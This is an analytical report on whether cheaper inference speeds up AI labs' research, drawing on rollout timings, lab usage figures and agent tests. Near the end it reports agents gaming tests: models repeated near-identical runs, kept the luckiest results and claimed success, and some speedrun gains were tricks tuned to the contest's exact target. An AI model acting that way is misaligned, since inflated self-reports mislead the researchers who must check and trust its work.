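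If a closed lab turned out to use something like DSA, it might not have copied it from DeepSeek. Every lab that serves long texts has the same problem with reading the cache, uses similar chips and reads the same research. *The Sparse Attention Landscape* (Zhang, 2026) traces DeepSeek's sparse attention to two lines of research that had developed in parallel for years, one on shrinking the cache and the other on reducing computation. Engineers at another lab, such as OpenAI, could have combined them before DeepSeek did.

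Among open-weight models, small details help show whether a lab copied a method or developed it independently. Kimi K3.1 Pro selects up to 2,048 tokens, the same number as DeepSeek-V3.2. Moonshot's files contain DeepSeek's name, and Tencent credits its sources. Closed labs don't reveal such details, so outsiders see only the price, speed and maximum text length. These would improve in much the same way whether the lab had copied a method or invented it.

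Timing doesn't show whether a lab adopted DeepSeek's methods either. If a lab cuts its prices three months after a DeepSeek paper, it may have adopted the method, finished a similar project of its own or accepted a smaller margin. In an online discussion of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one reader asked whether the big labs had already known about R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down, a question only people inside the labs could have answered.

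## How could cheaper inference speed up research?

Much of a lab's research consists of running models, so a lab can use cheaper inference in its research whether it invented the method or copied it. It can run more research agents, generate more rollouts for reinforcement learning, and produce and test more data. It can also move chips from serving to experiments, or spend the extra profit from customers on research. Faster output also helps, because it shortens work that must be done in sequence, but a method that makes tokens cheaper doesn't always generate them faster.

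### What a saving is worth

Suppose a lab spends a share f of its research budget on inference, and the rest on things such as training runs and salaries. If inference becomes k times cheaper, work that used to cost 1 now costs (1 − f) + f/k. The same budget therefore buys more research by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

| Inference's share of research cost (f) | 3 times cheaper | 5 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper | Free |
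|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate implies that the cost of inference falls threefold in about a year. If inference makes up 30% of a research budget, the same budget would buy less than 50% more even if inference were free.

Outsiders don't know f for any frontier lab, because companies group experiments, training, data generation and internal agents under one heading in their accounts. The value of f also depends on whether the budget includes salaries. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025. If half of that compute had gone to inference, f would be 50% of a budget that covered only compute, but 36% of one that also included staff.

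Each saving also makes the next one less valuable. If inference makes up 80% of a lab's costs, a fivefold saving on inference multiplies the lab's research by about 2.8 and reduces inference to 44% of its costs. A second fivefold saving would then multiply its research by about 1.6. The lab can raise inference's share again by choosing methods that use more of it, as the industry did when it turned to reinforcement learning.

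The formula assumes the lab expands everything in the same proportions. The gain could be larger if cheap inference can replace expensive work, for instance if an agent finds a bug before a costly training run. It could be smaller if the extra agents have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

### More research agents

Cheaper tokens let a lab run more agents for the same money. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that some of Apple's software engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day. That budget buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or about 25 million from the open model Kimi K2.6. At the lower price, an engineer could direct five agents instead of one, or have one agent make five attempts at a task and keep the version that passes its tests.

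*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the work such agents could take on, drawing on a July 2025 workshop with staff from frontier labs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and build simulated environments, and the participants saw the most value from AI in this kind of work. Research scientists choose hypotheses and decide which experiments are worth the compute. More agents would help less with this work unless they also had good judgement.

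Spending more on inference doesn't improve results proportionally. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, one agent solved 28.5% of the tasks for $2,828, while another solved 57.6% for $1,686. On the same leaderboard, setting models to reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most runs. These were older models, but a lab that buys more tokens can still waste them.

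### More rollouts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers the best evidence of how much inference goes into research, because engineers have timed the stages of each step: generating rollouts, scoring them and training on the results.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, timed these stages for a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 H800 chips. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, did the same for 32-billion-parameter models at ByteDance. A survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, adds measurements on requests from a production service. *PEARL* (2026) covers an 8-billion-parameter agent that learned to repair software.

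| Source | Task | Time spent on rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 72% |
| Gao and colleagues | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 66% |
| Gao and colleagues | Answers graded by another model | 71% |
| He and colleagues | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| He and colleagues | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| He and colleagues | Up to 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |
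| Gholipour and colleagues | Shorter, production-style answers | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Long chains of reasoning | 58% |
| *PEARL* | Software repair by an agent | 82% |

Much of the variation comes from differences in answer length. In one of He and colleagues' runs, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps as the model learned to reason for longer. The *PEARL* figure is higher than it looks, because rollouts already had four times as many chips as training.

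Part of this time is spent waiting. Gao and colleagues found that three quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000. If the trainer waits for the whole batch, chips with short answers sit idle until the last answer is done. In one step that He and colleagues recorded, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout stage. Agents also wait for their tools, such as when a program runs its tests, and cheaper tokens don't shorten that wait.

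The effect of faster rollouts on the whole run depends on the schedule. When rollouts and training take turns, the budget formula also applies to time, with f as the share of time spent on rollouts. In computing this is known as Amdahl's law. *Moebius* (2026), which presents a system for serving mixture-of-experts models, uses it to project that making rollouts 1.16 to 1.25 times as fast would make the whole run 1.10 to 1.20 times as fast.

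Many labs instead generate the next rollouts while the trainer works on the previous ones. Each step then takes as long as the slower of the two, which is usually the rollouts. In a coding run described in *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer spent 331 seconds of a typical step waiting for rollouts, and up to 702 seconds. In such cases, nearly all the time saved in generation also comes off the run. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction, the drafting technique DeepSeek also uses, made rollouts 1.46 times as fast. If generation and training took turns, and generation took 70% of the time, that would make the run only 1.28 times as fast.

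Faster generation shortens each step only until generation takes less time than training. In *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), training takes about 250 seconds per step. The longest rollout, at 16,000 tokens, takes 446 seconds at 36 tokens per second and 157 seconds at 102. By these figures, making generation 2.8 times as fast would make the step only 1.8 times as fast, because the system would then be waiting for the trainer. The paper's method avoids generation altogether by training on stored rollouts, which takes 110 seconds per step, so labs can also spend less on rollouts without making inference cheaper.

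A lab may prefer to spend the same amount and generate more attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time. In eight attempts, it has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. GRPO trains the model on differences in score between attempts, so the model learns nothing from the problem if all eight fail. If each attempt costs a fifth as much, the lab can afford 40, which raises the chance of at least one success to 87% and lets the model learn from hard problems more often.

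The high shares in the table apply only to reinforcement learning and come from models much smaller than the frontier labs' best. If reinforcement learning took 40% of a lab's research budget and rollouts took 80% of that, rollouts would contribute 32 percentage points to f. Agents and data generation would add more.

### Synthetic data and testing

Labs also use models to prepare training material for other models. Toner and colleagues report that models now filter training data and grade solutions at massive scale, work that used to require human judgement. One lab employee at the workshop was using internal AI tools to create about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. An environment is a simulated task with a way to score attempts, so each new one increases demand for rollouts.

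Testing takes a lot of inference too. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, or under $2 an attempt. But one attempt is weak evidence of reliability. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on one run to 25% when it had to be consistent over eight runs. Running every attempt on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. If tokens cost a fifth as much, it would cost about $64,000.

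Some tests require a lot of training as well as inference. In MLE-Bench, agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions and train models for them. One pass costs about $5,500, of which $2,700 is for the chips the agents train on. If tokens were ten times cheaper, a pass would still cost about $3,000. Evaluating a single new design on The Well, a set of tests for models of physical systems, takes 960 H100-hours, nearly all of it training. A lab trying out new model designs has costs more like these, so cheaper tokens save it little.

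### Serving capacity and rebound

A lab that serves its models more efficiently needs fewer chips for the same customers and can give the rest to its researchers. In early 2025, DeepSeek moved chips from serving to research every night, when demand fell. *ROSE* (2026) presents a system for running reinforcement learning rollouts on chips reserved for serving.

Lower costs can also attract so much new use that they free no compute for research. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose a lab splits 100 units of compute evenly between serving customers and research, and the compute needed per token then halves. If use stays the same, serving needs only 25 units, which frees 25 for research. If use doubles, serving needs all 50 again and frees nothing. If use triples, serving needs 75 units, which takes 25 away from research.

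Research still gains something when use doubles, because its own inference also takes less compute. The last two columns of the table use the budget formula to show how much research the remaining compute supports, measured in the units of compute that research would have needed before the saving. The figure before the saving was 50.

| Customers' use | Compute for serving | Compute for research | Research bought if f = 30% | Research bought if f = 80% |
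|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25 | 75 | 88 | 125 |
| Doubles | 50 | 50 | 59 | 83 |
| Triples | 75 | 25 | 29 | 42 |

In this example, research loses out only if use grows more than 2.3-fold at the lower share, or 2.8-fold at the higher one.

Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens processed is growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. The world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips. Compute per token would therefore have to fall about 2.9-fold a year to keep serving from taking a larger share of the chips. That is close to the threefold yearly saving that Gundlach and colleagues found, which suggests that new use takes up most of the compute that better methods save.

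This comparison is rough because the threefold figure holds a model's ability fixed, while customers keep moving to better models, and because Epoch AI calls its own demand estimates highly uncertain. Price doesn't explain all of the growth in use, since models also became much more useful over the same period and agents read far more text than chatbots did. Epoch AI still expects efficiency to create new demand, as more uses become worth their cost.

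Recent price changes don't settle how strongly customers respond to price. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) describes price rises early in 2026, followed by a series of cuts. OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July would make a good natural experiment because the price changed on one day, but studying it would require usage figures from before and after. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) reported that customers were increasingly wary of the cost of AI, which suggests that they care about their total bills as well as the price per token.

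A lab doesn't have to meet all the demand. It can raise prices or limit use, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, and keep the chips for research. This gives up revenue that could pay for more chips later, so the 100 units in the example are fixed only in the short run.

### Revenue and Amodei's argument

Cheaper serving raises the profit on each token if prices stay the same. Halving Anthropic's $2.7 billion serving bill for 2025 would have freed enough money to increase its research compute by a third. If competitors had forced Anthropic to cut its prices by the same amount, customers would have kept that money, and Anthropic would have gained only from any extra sales.

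The largest labs also pay for research with investors' money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's share-sale prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A better margin on one month's tokens therefore made little difference to what it could spend on research that month. But the company had also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, which it can't pay for without far more revenue or new investment. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, so much of any future profit would probably go to research.

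Amodei argues that a more intelligent system is so valuable that companies put all of their efficiency gains into training smarter models, "limited only by the company's financial resources", rather than use fewer chips. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he said that spending had grown faster than costs had fallen. He was talking mainly about training, but the same reasoning applies to inference for research, because it also helps make the next model.

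Labs' spending fits his account. Anthropic's compute bill grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Meanwhile, the cost of a given level of ability kept falling. Cheaper AI therefore didn't lead these two companies to shrink their budgets, though efficiency may not have caused the increase, since revenue and investment were also growing quickly.

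His argument would fail if better models stopped paying for themselves. If customers had little need for a model that cost ten times as much and solved more coding tasks, a lab would do better to serve its existing model at lower cost and keep the savings.

The argument would also fail for a lab that needs the savings elsewhere. A company that can't raise more money may have to use them to cover its losses. One in a price war may have to pass them on to customers, and one with an overloaded service may use the freed chips to serve customers because that brings in money sooner than research would. Smaller developers are more vulnerable to these pressures than OpenAI or Anthropic. MiniMax, for example, had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025.

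### Cheaper and faster

The price of inference determines how many tokens a lab can afford, and its speed determines how soon each agent finishes. A lab that wants to test a thousand independent ideas can run a thousand slow, cheap agents in parallel. If each idea depends on the result of the last, the lab will benefit from faster agents but not much from additional ones.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a service tier called Ultrafast, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times standard speed on chips from Cerebras. It generates up to 750 tokens per second, which implies a standard speed of about 54. An agent that had to write 500,000 tokens one after another would need about two and a half hours at standard speed and 11 minutes on Ultrafast.

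OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes how faster output affects the company's own research. Staff commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning. With Ultrafast, the company sees this cycle shortening enough to fit several rounds into a working day. OpenAI gives no measurements, and the change is possible only where the model spends most of the night generating text. For example, if an eight-hour cycle consists of six hours of training and two hours of an agent generating text, output 14 times as fast shortens it to a little over six hours. Access to Ultrafast was limited, and OpenAI planned to expand it as capacity grew.

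Faster inference often costs more. OpenAI's Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed at twice the price. Speed costs more partly because chips process many users' requests together in batches. Larger batches make each token cheaper, because more users share each read of the model's parameters, but they take longer to process.

Epoch AI estimates how serving more users at once affects cost and speed for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. In the idealised version of its model, going from 100 simultaneous users to 870 cuts the cost per token about sixfold and slows each user's output by 30%. Beyond that, the chips have no spare arithmetic capacity, so doubling the number of users halves everyone's speed without lowering the cost per token. A lab can therefore run many requests at once when generating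 data, since nobody is waiting, and fewer when an agent is working with a researcher.

Some methods make inference cheaper by making it slower. In *LongStraw*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out reinforcement learning on texts of two million tokens with only 32 Nvidia H20 chips. Their software processes the prompt once and then trains on one answer at a time, so it never holds the calculations for all the answers in memory at once. This takes longer but needs far fewer chips, so a lab without a large cluster can run experiments it otherwise couldn't.

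Other methods, such as a smaller cache and speculative decoding, improve both price and speed. Epoch AI estimates that good speculative decoding triples how fast a system writes at a given batch size, and multiplies its total output by 1.6 to 2 when prompt reading is included. DeepSeek's MLA and DSpark also improve both, so they are more useful for research than their effect on price alone would make them.

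### A lab's costs and public prices

Researchers inside a lab benefit when its inference costs fall, but outside researchers who buy tokens benefit only when the price falls. The lab's costs and prices can change independently.

In July 2026, OpenAI reduced its cost of serving GPT-5.6 Sol without changing Sol's standard price. Sol had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs on the chips, in a process led by people, which helped reduce the cost by 20%, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). In the budget formula, k was therefore 1.25 for researchers at OpenAI and 1 for everyone else. A k of 1.25 lets a research budget buy 6% more if inference is 30% of its cost, and 19% more if it is 80%.

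Luna's price, by contrast, fell by 80%, so k was 5 for outsiders. OpenAI attributed the cut to greater efficiency, while Reuters pointed to competition from cheaper Chinese models. Any part of the cut that came from OpenAI accepting a smaller margin didn't make inference cheaper for its own researchers. Public prices are therefore a poor guide to how fast inference is getting cheaper for the labs' own research.

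A lab's internal cost also depends on whether it could have sold the tokens. When chips are idle, a million output tokens listed at $25 cost Anthropic less than $5 for its own researchers to use, by the rough estimate from its accounts. When customers are waiting for capacity, the same tokens can cost it up to $25 in lost sales. The advantage of working inside a lab is therefore smallest when demand is highest, unless management sets compute aside for research.

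Outside researchers have the most to gain when sellers charge little more than their costs. In June 2026, after DeepSeek cut its prices by 75%, an unnamed industry source told Global Times that the new prices were close to the cost of the electricity needed to generate the tokens. If so, a university group could run agents for about what it cost DeepSeek to run them, until the company raised its prices in August.

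## What has been measured inside labs and in outside tests?

OpenAI has published the fullest figures on how much inference a frontier lab's own researchers use. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation used coding agents only modestly in January. By mid-August, the median member used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and a member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In an earlier analysis, OpenAI found that median use in its research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

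Epoch AI puts early-career research pay at OpenAI at $350,000 a year, or about $1,400 per working day. At list prices, the median researcher's tokens cost about 40% of that salary, and a 90th-percentile researcher's tokens cost five times the salary. But The Rundown AI cautions that list prices don't show what OpenAI pays to run its models. If its costs are about a fifth of its prices, as Anthropic's seem to be, the median researcher's agents cost about $120 a day and a 90th-percentile researcher's about $1,400. Cheaper inference would then save OpenAI little on the median researcher but a great deal on one at the 90th percentile.

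In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every eight-hour workday of human labour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) called this more than three days of "research output", but the figure measures only running time. Eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent finding a serious bug.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level in August since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. However, the company's available compute had also grown significantly since 2025, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments even without agents.

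OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work. In January, agents used most of their tokens on code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning still used a minimal share of tokens. Agents could have more influence on plans than that share suggests, since a decision can take very few tokens, but OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

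Agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them also generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, according to an AI classifier that OpenAI used to review the sessions. These results exclude tasks with unclear outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

These interventions limit how much a lab can gain from cheaper tokens. If each task takes 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, one person can supervise at most 24 tasks in an eight-hour day, however little the tokens cost. A more reliable model would raise that limit, but a cheaper one of the same quality would do so only if the researcher could spend the savings on extra attempts or automatic checks that reduced the need to intervene.

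### GPT-5.6 Sol's work on its own inference

OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to make GPT-5.6 Sol cheaper to run, which is the clearest published case of a model's inference being used for research that makes inference cheaper. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) gives figures for two gains.

The first came from the code that turns a user's text into the next token. Sol looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. It then rewrote many of the kernels, the programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on the chips. These changes and Sol's other kernel improvements cut the total cost of serving by 20%.

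The second came from the small draft model that Sol uses for speculative decoding. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It also started and monitored the training run, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

A 20% lower cost means 1.25 times as much output per dollar. If the draft model's gain also applied in full, the total would be about 1.44 times (1.25 × 1.15), but it is probably lower because a draft model speeds up writing, not the reading of prompts. If inference makes up half of a research budget, a 1.44-fold gain lets the lab do about 18% more research for the same money. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, inference gets 1.44 times cheaper in about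 four months, so Sol's contribution was useful but in line with the normal pace of improvement.

OpenAI's staff had already trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two chip-programming languages that OpenAI maintains. They had also invested heavily in tools for checking Sol's code, including FpSan, which helps confirm that a rewritten kernel is correct. OpenAI describes the kernel work as autonomous in this account but as led by people in another. These descriptions can both be right if people chose the problem and verified the answer while Sol did the programming.

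This kind of work suits an agent because it can quickly measure whether new code is faster and still gives the right results. OpenAI hasn't said how many tokens or chip-hours Sol used, how long its engineers spent on the project, or how much of the gain they would have found without Sol. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much Sol sped up the work, or whether cheaper tokens would have helped it find more improvements.

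Sol also did much of the post-training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a prompt that The Decoder described as fairly underspecified. OpenAI said the work saved its researchers several weeks. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page system card for Luna, which describes the model's testing, doesn't mention this.

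### What an agent's improvements cost

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, used the contest to estimate when it makes financial sense to hire an AI agent instead of a person.

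METR first estimated how much human work went into making training faster. Two of the most prolific contributors said that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours in total. Those six made training 9.8% faster, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every contribution, then raised those estimates because the model's figures for the six known cases were too low. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% gain costs roughly $2,500. Neither method counts the work of researchers elsewhere whose papers inspired some of the ideas.

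METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and chips, and had 32 H100s to use. For each agent, METR looked for the budget B at which it did exactly as well as a person would have done with the same money:

agent's gain at budget B, in percent = B ÷ $2,500

METR calls this budget the expenditure horizon. An agent is better value than a person on smaller budgets but worse value on larger ones, because agents find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Their apparent gains disappeared when METR remeasured the final programs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table shows how the results for the two best models depend on the assumed cost of human progress.

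| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up that survived re-testing | about 1% | about 1.5% |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $160 | $120 |
| Horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $9,400 | $14,400 |

Even these gains somewhat overstate what the agents achieved. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's. Some of the rest were tricks tuned to the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before the model reached it.

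Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and tokens for the other 10% to 30%. By the budget formula, free tokens would have made the same money go only 1.11 to 1.43 times as far. The best agents gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, and a factor of 1.43 is about half a doubling, so free inference would have helped less on this task than doubling the budget.

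METR's setup inflated experiments' share of the cost because it kept all 32 chips reserved for the agents whether or not they needed them. Tokens would make up more of the cost in a leaner setup, but METR judged that lower costs would not much change the largest speed-up the agents could reach. The two human contributors needed far less hardware. Each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, 25 between them, and one said that ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck.

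The speedrun is also a very small version of what a frontier lab does, and newer models may do better. In a similar contest to train an image classifier, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also made most of their gains by shortening the training schedule. Anthropic's later Fable model contributed new ideas and got the best score.

### Tests of open-ended research

Agents have had more trouble with research that doesn't start from a program to speed up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a new post-training method. Each had 3,000 chip-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither agent had seen.

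On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and after the same amount of time it had achieved only 15%. It also seems to have relied on earlier methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did nothing useful.

Both models' write-ups suggested success, but the models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. They did this even though their own reasoning indicated that it would inflate their scores. A lab can't use such results until a person has checked them, so cheaper tokens could add to researchers' checking work instead of speeding up progress.

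Newer models did better, partly because the answer, SDPO, was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. These failures suggest that agents still have trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out. The test covers only one invention, though, and a different one might have been easier.

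Kirgis and colleagues gave agents even more freedom. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers, gave an agent six days to write its own paper on each, and had the original authors grade the results as conference reviewers. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of Anthropic credits for each paper and separate credits for chips. It did all the engineering without help. The original authors rejected both of the agent's papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

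In both runs, the agent finished with more than half of its token budget unspent, although the researchers had encouraged it to use the rest. It abandoned its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and tested its ideas on small data sets it had assembled itself. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human graders later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of changing the research. Halving Anthropic's prices would probably not have improved either paper.

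Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions themselves in their own way. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, so the model and software don't seem to explain the failure. The result may not hold for the models of late 2026, which Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested.

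METR's latest results show the same split between engineering and judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's estimates of the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the original estimates, that length doubled every four months. After adding much longer tasks, METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

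### Estimates of the overall speed-up

Task tests can't measure how much faster a whole lab is moving, so another approach is to ask its staff. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, employees estimated their own productivity gain at around fourfold, and a METR survey found a gain of around twofold. Anthropic and METR both advised caution about these estimates. Anthropic also said that Mythos had increased the amount of code its engineers merged eightfold, but nobody knows how much progress an extra line of code brings.

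In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey to support its conclusions about the risk of AI speeding up the company's research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier work had also shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to questions like these.

Another way is to look at how fast a lab's models improve. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures:

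| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Share of the current acceleration that METR attributes to AI | perhaps 80% |

METR calls the last figure substantially uncertain. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust, including the part about AI's share.

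Anthropic's own estimates had been close to METR's. In a document published in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

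The cause of the acceleration is disputed, and it matters more for the price of inference than the acceleration's exact size. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But labs also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy them more research compute at the same time. In a model where progress depends on both labour and experiments, counting that compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to under 50%.

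Tadepalli's figure depends on an assumption about how closely the compute followed the gains in productivity, which outsiders can't check. But Tadepalli is right that a lab that gets agents and more chips at the same time can credit the agents with progress that the chips made possible.

### What part did price play?

None of these studies separates the effect of cheaper inference from the effects of better models and larger chip fleets. The growth in use at OpenAI suggests that price was the smaller cause. Median use by researchers there rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. If the cost of a given ability fell threefold per year, it would have dropped by a factor of about 1.9 over that period. For the fall in cost alone to explain the growth, every 10% saving would have had to nearly double use. It's much more likely that researchers used agents more because the agents could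 do more of their work. The Decoder also reported that token output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6.

The outside tests also suggest that cheaper tokens would have made little difference for the models they covered. In METR's speedrun, experiments cost much more than tokens. Kirgis and colleagues' agent left money unspent, and Epoch AI's agents failed in ways that more tokens would probably not have fixed. But the agents in these tests worked alone, so the results don't show how much cheap tokens help a good researcher directing agents. None of the tests measured how cheaper rollouts would affect reinforcement learning.

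Faster research also makes inference cheaper by producing better serving methods, as Sol's work on its own kernels did. Inference would therefore get cheaper in a lab that was speeding up for other reasons. The distinction between price and ability is also partly artificial, because a model that finishes a job in one attempt instead of five makes the job cheaper even if each token costs the same.

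### An experiment that would isolate price

A lab could settle much of this with a randomised experiment on its own research teams. It would keep everyone on the same version of the same model for, say, twelve weeks, and give each team a fixed allowance of tokens and a separate allowance of chip-hours for experiments. Teams could not exchange one for the other. The lab would then assign the teams at random to four groups:

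| | Normal experiment compute | Extra experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normal token allowance | A | B |
| Three times the tokens | C | D |

Tripling the tokens imitates about a year's fall in the cost of inference. Because the model doesn't change, the difference C − A shows what cheaper inference alone contributes. If the extra chip-hours in group B cost the lab as much as the extra tokens in group C, then comparing B with C shows which is the better use of the money. The last group tests whether the two work better together:

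interaction = (D − B) − (C − A)

A large positive result would mean that cheap tokens help most when researchers also have the chips to test what their agents produce. If the teams in group C didn't use their extra tokens, the lab would learn that price had not been limiting their token use.

The lab would need a better measure of output than tokens, lines of code or experiments run, since agents can raise all three without improving anything. Reviewers who didn't know which group a team belonged to could repeat each claimed improvement at a fixed scale and measure its compute multiplier. The speedrun and Epoch AI's test both show why reviewers couldn't rely on an agent's own report.

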